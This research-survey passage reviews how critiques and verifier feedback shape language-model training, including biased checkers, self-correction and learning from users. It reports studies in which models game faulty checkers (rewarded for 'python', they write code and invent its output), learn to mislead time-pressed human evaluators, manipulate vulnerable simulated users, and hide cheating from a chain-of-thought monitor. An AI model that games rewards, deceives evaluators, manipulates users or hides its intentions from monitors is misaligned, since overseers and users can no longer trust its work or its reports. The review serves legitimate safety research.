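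An easier measure is whether the critic correctly calls an answer right or wrong. But *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) notes that guessing gives the correct verdict half the time, so many critiques with faulty reasoning earn the full reward, such as one that correctly rejects the answer 25 but gives "1 + 1 is 3" as the reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that critics trained only on outcomes wrote superficial and repetitive comments. They used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, while critics that also learned from people's written comments used 4,436, although a wide vocabulary is only a rough sign of specific advice.

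*Recovering Reliable Supervision* also tested specificity, as part of a training method called CriticOPD. The critic marks the errors in a failed solution, and the student keeps its text up to the last error and rewrites the rest with the critique and the correct answer in view. Training then teaches the student to write the new ending without that help. On six maths tests, this raised a small model's average from 50.1% to 54.7%, compared with the same kind of distillation without critiques. Changing what the student saw while rewriting had these effects:

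| Feedback during the rewrite | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Critique without the answer | −0.85 |
| Generic feedback | −1.46 |
| Answer without the critique | −5.90 |

Generic feedback kept about two-thirds of the gain, perhaps because the critic still chose where the rewrite began. Giving only the answer was worse than giving no feedback, probably because the student learned to state answers without deriving them.

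It is harder to measure what a critic has learned to optimize, but its reward gives some indication. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that critics rewarded based only on the learner's revisions got better at judging either correct answers or incorrect ones, and worse at judging the other kind. An extra reward for fixing wrong answers made a critic more aggressive, which increased the risk that the learner would change correct answers to wrong ones.

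### Why more rounds do not cure bias

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which is worth 0.3 less than the other. After each round, the critic names the action it considers better. If the critic always names the worse action, a learner that follows its advice loses 0.3 per round, or 30 over 100 rounds.

More comments make this learner more confident in its mistake. If it assumes that each comment is independent and 70% likely to be right, ten identical comments give odds of (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, in favour of the worse action. Xu and colleagues rule out such critics by assuming that feedback is unbiased.

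Suppose the critic really is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent. The majority view among 25 comments will then be wrong less than 2% of the time. Even if the learner took the worse action in all of the first 25 rounds and then followed the majority view, its expected loss over 100 rounds would be only about 7.9.

The same contrast appears in training on rewards. If a checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones at random, a correct answer earns 0.5 more on average than a wrong one. The signal is half as strong as a perfect checker's, but it points in the right direction. Earlier studies therefore concluded that errors mostly delay learning.

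Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when the errors follow a pattern. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect checker:

| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | slower, with a similar final result |
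| Accepts answers that are nearly right | stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | collapses to almost no correct answers |

The learner could avoid the rejected format and keep improving. But when the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, which left little to learn from. The two words had different effects because they encouraged different habits. Models rewarded for "Certainly" added the word to mostly sound arithmetic, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code, invented its output, and in one example gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

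A checker's accuracy before training poorly predicted whether training would collapse. Training could collapse even when the checker had accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the learner produced more and more of the wrong answers that the checker accepted. This is an extreme form of the over-optimisation that Ye and Benton saw with their proxies.

Random errors can still do harm, however. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that performance fell by up to 11.4% as the share of wrong labels rose. Models trained with only wrong labels did worse than models rewarded just for the format of their answers. One possible reason is that a mislabeled question is graded against the same wrong answer every time it comes up, so errors that are random across questions still create a consistent bias on each mislabeled one.

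The effect also depends on the learner. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with each model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the labels were wrong, while Llama models tended to earn high training rewards but generalise poorly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, adds that random errors lower the final result when training has a fixed budget and a penalty for moving away from the original model.

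These experiments corrupted scores, whereas *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) corrupted the comments themselves during training in BabyAI, a simple simulated world. Each comment told the agent to keep or change an action, and the researchers flipped some at random. Training remained effective when only 70% of the comments were accurate, which the paper attributes to a limit on how far each update could move the model. This is encouraging, but each comment held only one bit of information and the errors had no pattern. A critic that always misjudged the same action would be a much harder test.

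### Can a model correct itself?

Self-correction can be biased because the critic may share the learner's misunderstandings. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked models to review their reasoning without outside information. Accuracy generally failed to improve and sometimes fell. They also noted that some earlier studies reporting success had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

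That detail matters because a model can spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. Suppose a model flags 80% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, and that half of the flagged answers in each group change from wrong to right or from right to wrong:

| Correct out of 100 at first | Fixed | Spoiled | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 9 | 67 |
| 90 | 4 | 13.5 | 80.5 |

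The same self-critic helps the weaker solver but harms the stronger one. If a checker stopped the process at every correct answer, the third column would disappear and both solvers would appear to benefit.

Some of the apparent disagreement among later studies may come from differences like these. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark, reports significant gains from self-correction, especially on complex tasks. Methods that consulted outside sources gave steadier improvements. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, the small advantage of a model's own comments over plain retries varied from task to task. These are the average gains over ten attempts, in percentage points:

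| Task | Retrying without comments | Own comments | Best available teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

A checker ended each dialogue at the first correct answer, so even these modest gains from self-criticism don't contradict Huang and colleagues.

Models may correct themselves more readily while they are still writing. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' reasoning and let them continue. A range of open models, including some without special training in long reasoning, often corrected the errors. But a planted error may be easier to notice than one a model makes naturally.

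*Recovering Reliable Supervision* tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on natural errors by having it continue a smaller model's failed solutions from various points. On problems it could usually solve, its accuracy fell from 82% when it started from scratch to 29% when it continued from near the end of a failed solution. The share of its attempts that ended with the smaller model's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. Yet when asked to report errors, it was about as accurate in the cases where it continued badly as in those where it continued well. Asking for a critique can therefore elicit knowledge that the model fails to use when it continues a solution.

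### When models do not use good feedback

Even correct, specific feedback doesn't help a learner that can't act on it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to give models almost ideal feedback. GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, the solution where one was available, and all previous attempts, then explained the mistake. A filter masked the final answer if the explanation contained it. The learners were three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each with up to ten attempts per problem on nine sets of tasks.

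Detailed feedback helped a great deal. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But no model reached the accuracy it would have had by using all the sound feedback. Even the best models fell short by 15% to 25% on AIME and by 3% to 8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Another model classified Claude's remaining errors by cause. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, depending on the task and the version of Claude. Two people checked 50 errors from each task and agreed with 96% of the model's classifications. The 100% figure for AIME is based on very few problems because the whole test has only 30.

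Some of the failures that *Feedback Friction* calls resistance may instead reflect a lack of ability. No model exceeded 20% on a task that applied the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary numbers, and a clear explanation does not guarantee that a model can carry out every step. Other failures do look like resistance. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after feedback that those options were wrong. Removing previous answers from a batch of 25 new samples improved accuracy but did not close the gap. Neither a model's confidence in its first answer nor its familiarity with the topic explained the gap.

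Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed any doubt about the feedback by using a program as the critic. Models had to write text with an exact number of words, particular words in particular places, or a combination of rules about sentences. After each attempt, the program listed every remaining violation, such as how many words to add. With up to eight revisions, these were the success rates for some of the 19 models, in percent:

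| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

The strongest 2026 models had almost no trouble, so Feedback Friction is not a fixed limit of language models. But these rules are much simpler than Olympiad problems, and the results don't show whether the same models would use every hint about a difficult proof.

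Among weaker models, size was a poor predictor of performance. Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen3 32B by a wide margin at hitting an exact length. It still led three other models by at least 42.5 points when the models being compared started from the same draft. One larger Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged when asked for changes ranging from cutting ten words to adding twenty. A correct comment that works well for one model may therefore do nothing for another.

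### Learning from users

People can supply information that no program or model has. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models revise flawed answers with and without a user's comment. On naturalistic examples, a large model resolved 70% of the issues without the comment and 89% with it. A small model resolved 26% without it and 53% with it. An issue counted as resolved if the revision dealt with the user's complaint, which is not quite the same as making the answer more accurate.

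Users also reveal what they think without writing a critique. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) used such reactions in a game played by people and an 8-billion-parameter model. Each person described three to five target shapes out of ten, and the model tried to select them. The person might say "great" or move on to the next shape after a good choice, and might rephrase the description or tell the model to undo its choice after a bad one.

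Each training round worked as follows:

1. The model played about 330 games with people.
2. The original version of the model read each conversation and labelled the person's reaction to each move as positive or negative. It did not know the targets or the result of the game.
3. Fine-tuning on the moves with positive labels produced the model for the next round.

Over six rounds of deployment and retraining, the share of successful games rose from 31% to 82%. To check whether people had improved at the game, Chen and colleagues brought back the original model for the last round. It succeeded in only 33% of games, which shows that the improvement came almost entirely from training.

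The labels were reliable enough to learn from. When the model labelled a reaction positive, human annotators rated it positive or neutral more than 90% of the time. Versions that also trained on negative reactions did worse. A negative label rules out one selection but leaves many alternatives, and because the method reduced every reaction to a label, it discarded any hint about which alternative to choose.

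The game was also unusually safe for this kind of learning, because the person knew the right answer and wanted the model to find it. Chen and colleagues warn that a malicious user of a deployed system could reward harmful answers.

Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, tried to get a similar signal without waiting for a user. They wrote lists of positive replies, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and negative ones, such as "That makes no sense!" A language model playing the user then calculated how likely each reply would be after a given answer:

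reward = average log-probability of the positive replies − average log-probability of the negative replies

If the averages were −12 and −15, the answer would get a reward of 3. The full method averages this difference over lists about understanding, engagement and following instructions. For each prompt, the answers with the highest and lowest rewards form a pair for preference training such as DPO. This improved Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval by 4.45%. Training the simulated user on written feedback, reworded as a user's replies, made the rewards more accurate.

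The method uses few resources, but its reward is a model's prediction of approval. A confident wrong answer could also make the reply "That makes perfect sense!" more likely, especially if the user could not have spotted the mistake.

### Approval from people who are wrong or vulnerable

Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this danger with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The evaluators had a few minutes to judge either answers to questions about long passages or solutions to programming problems. Training on human preferences made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for programming. Although the training did not ask for deception, it rewarded whatever persuaded the evaluators, who had little time and could not always tell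 a persuasive answer from a correct one.

Evaluators can at least try to be accurate, but users may approve of answers that harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

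Average approval would barely reflect this manipulation. If it raised approval from 0.5 to 0.9 among 2% of users and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by 0.008. Training could still reinforce the behaviour, because manipulation earns clearly higher approval whenever the model detects a vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, so they demonstrated the incentive but did not measure how often deployed systems manipulate people.

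### Should critics comment on a model's reasoning?

A critic that sees only the final answer has to guess where a mistake began. The model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can show the step where it happened. CriticOPD depends on this because the student can rewrite from the last error only if the critic can find it.

The case against such feedback is that it can reward a model for hiding its cheating. Suppose a model writes that it will make a program pass the tests without solving the problem, and a critic penalises that statement. The model can avoid the penalty by solving the problem properly or by cheating without saying so. If the critic relies on the written reasoning, both earn the same reward.

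Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI observed the second outcome in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A weaker model could often detect cheating on programming tasks by reading a stronger model's reasoning. When the researchers made the weaker model's verdict part of the reward and trained heavily against it, the stronger model continued to cheat but learned to hide its intentions, which made the cheating harder to detect from its reasoning.

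OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This removes the direct reward for reasoning that looks good, but some indirect pressure may remain. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a habit learned in one could spread to the other.

The policy also gives up useful information about errors. CriticOPD's results show that comments on mathematical mistakes can help, and the student has little to gain from hiding such mistakes. The risk is greater when a comment penalises an intention, because the model can keep the intention and remove only the words. But even mathematical feedback can make reasoning less informative. Kim and colleagues' experiments with SDPO showed that a self-teacher that has seen the solution can train away expressions of doubt that the learner needs.

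### Checking, combining and renewing feedback

The best-supported remedy is to check the result of following a comment before learning from it, as Li and colleagues do in MulFeRL. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rewards a model generates for itself are limited by what it already knows, and that even occasional outside verification can correct them.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) trains a strong model on a weaker model's critiques. It keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique meets a set of written criteria. The criteria are meant to remove vague or irrelevant critiques, since a correct revision does not prove that the critique was good.

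Outside checks can have exploitable faults too, as the "python" experiment shows. Choosing the most accurate checker doesn't fully solve this, because what matters is whether the learner can find and repeatedly exploit the checker's mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models but trained better learners.

Using several critics helps if they make different mistakes. Three independent critics that are each right 70% of the time will give a correct majority verdict 78% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than one of them. McAleese and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since human reviewers working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. By contrast, averaging several gradings from the same proxy did not prevent over-optimisation in Ye and Benton's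 experiments. Using a model as a judge to filter out harmful answers is not reliably safe either. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, it helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

Fresh expert comments address a different problem, which is that a judge can become less accurate as the learner changes. They helped Ye and Benton's proxies, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found a similar benefit from updating a model that judges critiques. The fixed and updated versions started at a similar level, but the fixed one gradually got worse while the one that kept learning during training stayed accurate. But new comments from an expert with a consistent bias would repeat the bias. For example, the critic that favours the worse of two actions gives a fresh comment in every round, and each comment has the same bias.

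It may also be possible to train the learner to reject bad advice. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained with complete critiques in their prompts may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) trains models on plausible but misleading plans and rewards them for completing the task anyway. It uses good plans only in testing, to check whether the models can still benefit from them. This test is essential because a model that ignored all advice would do well in training. The method also needs tasks whose success can be judged without relying on the adviser.
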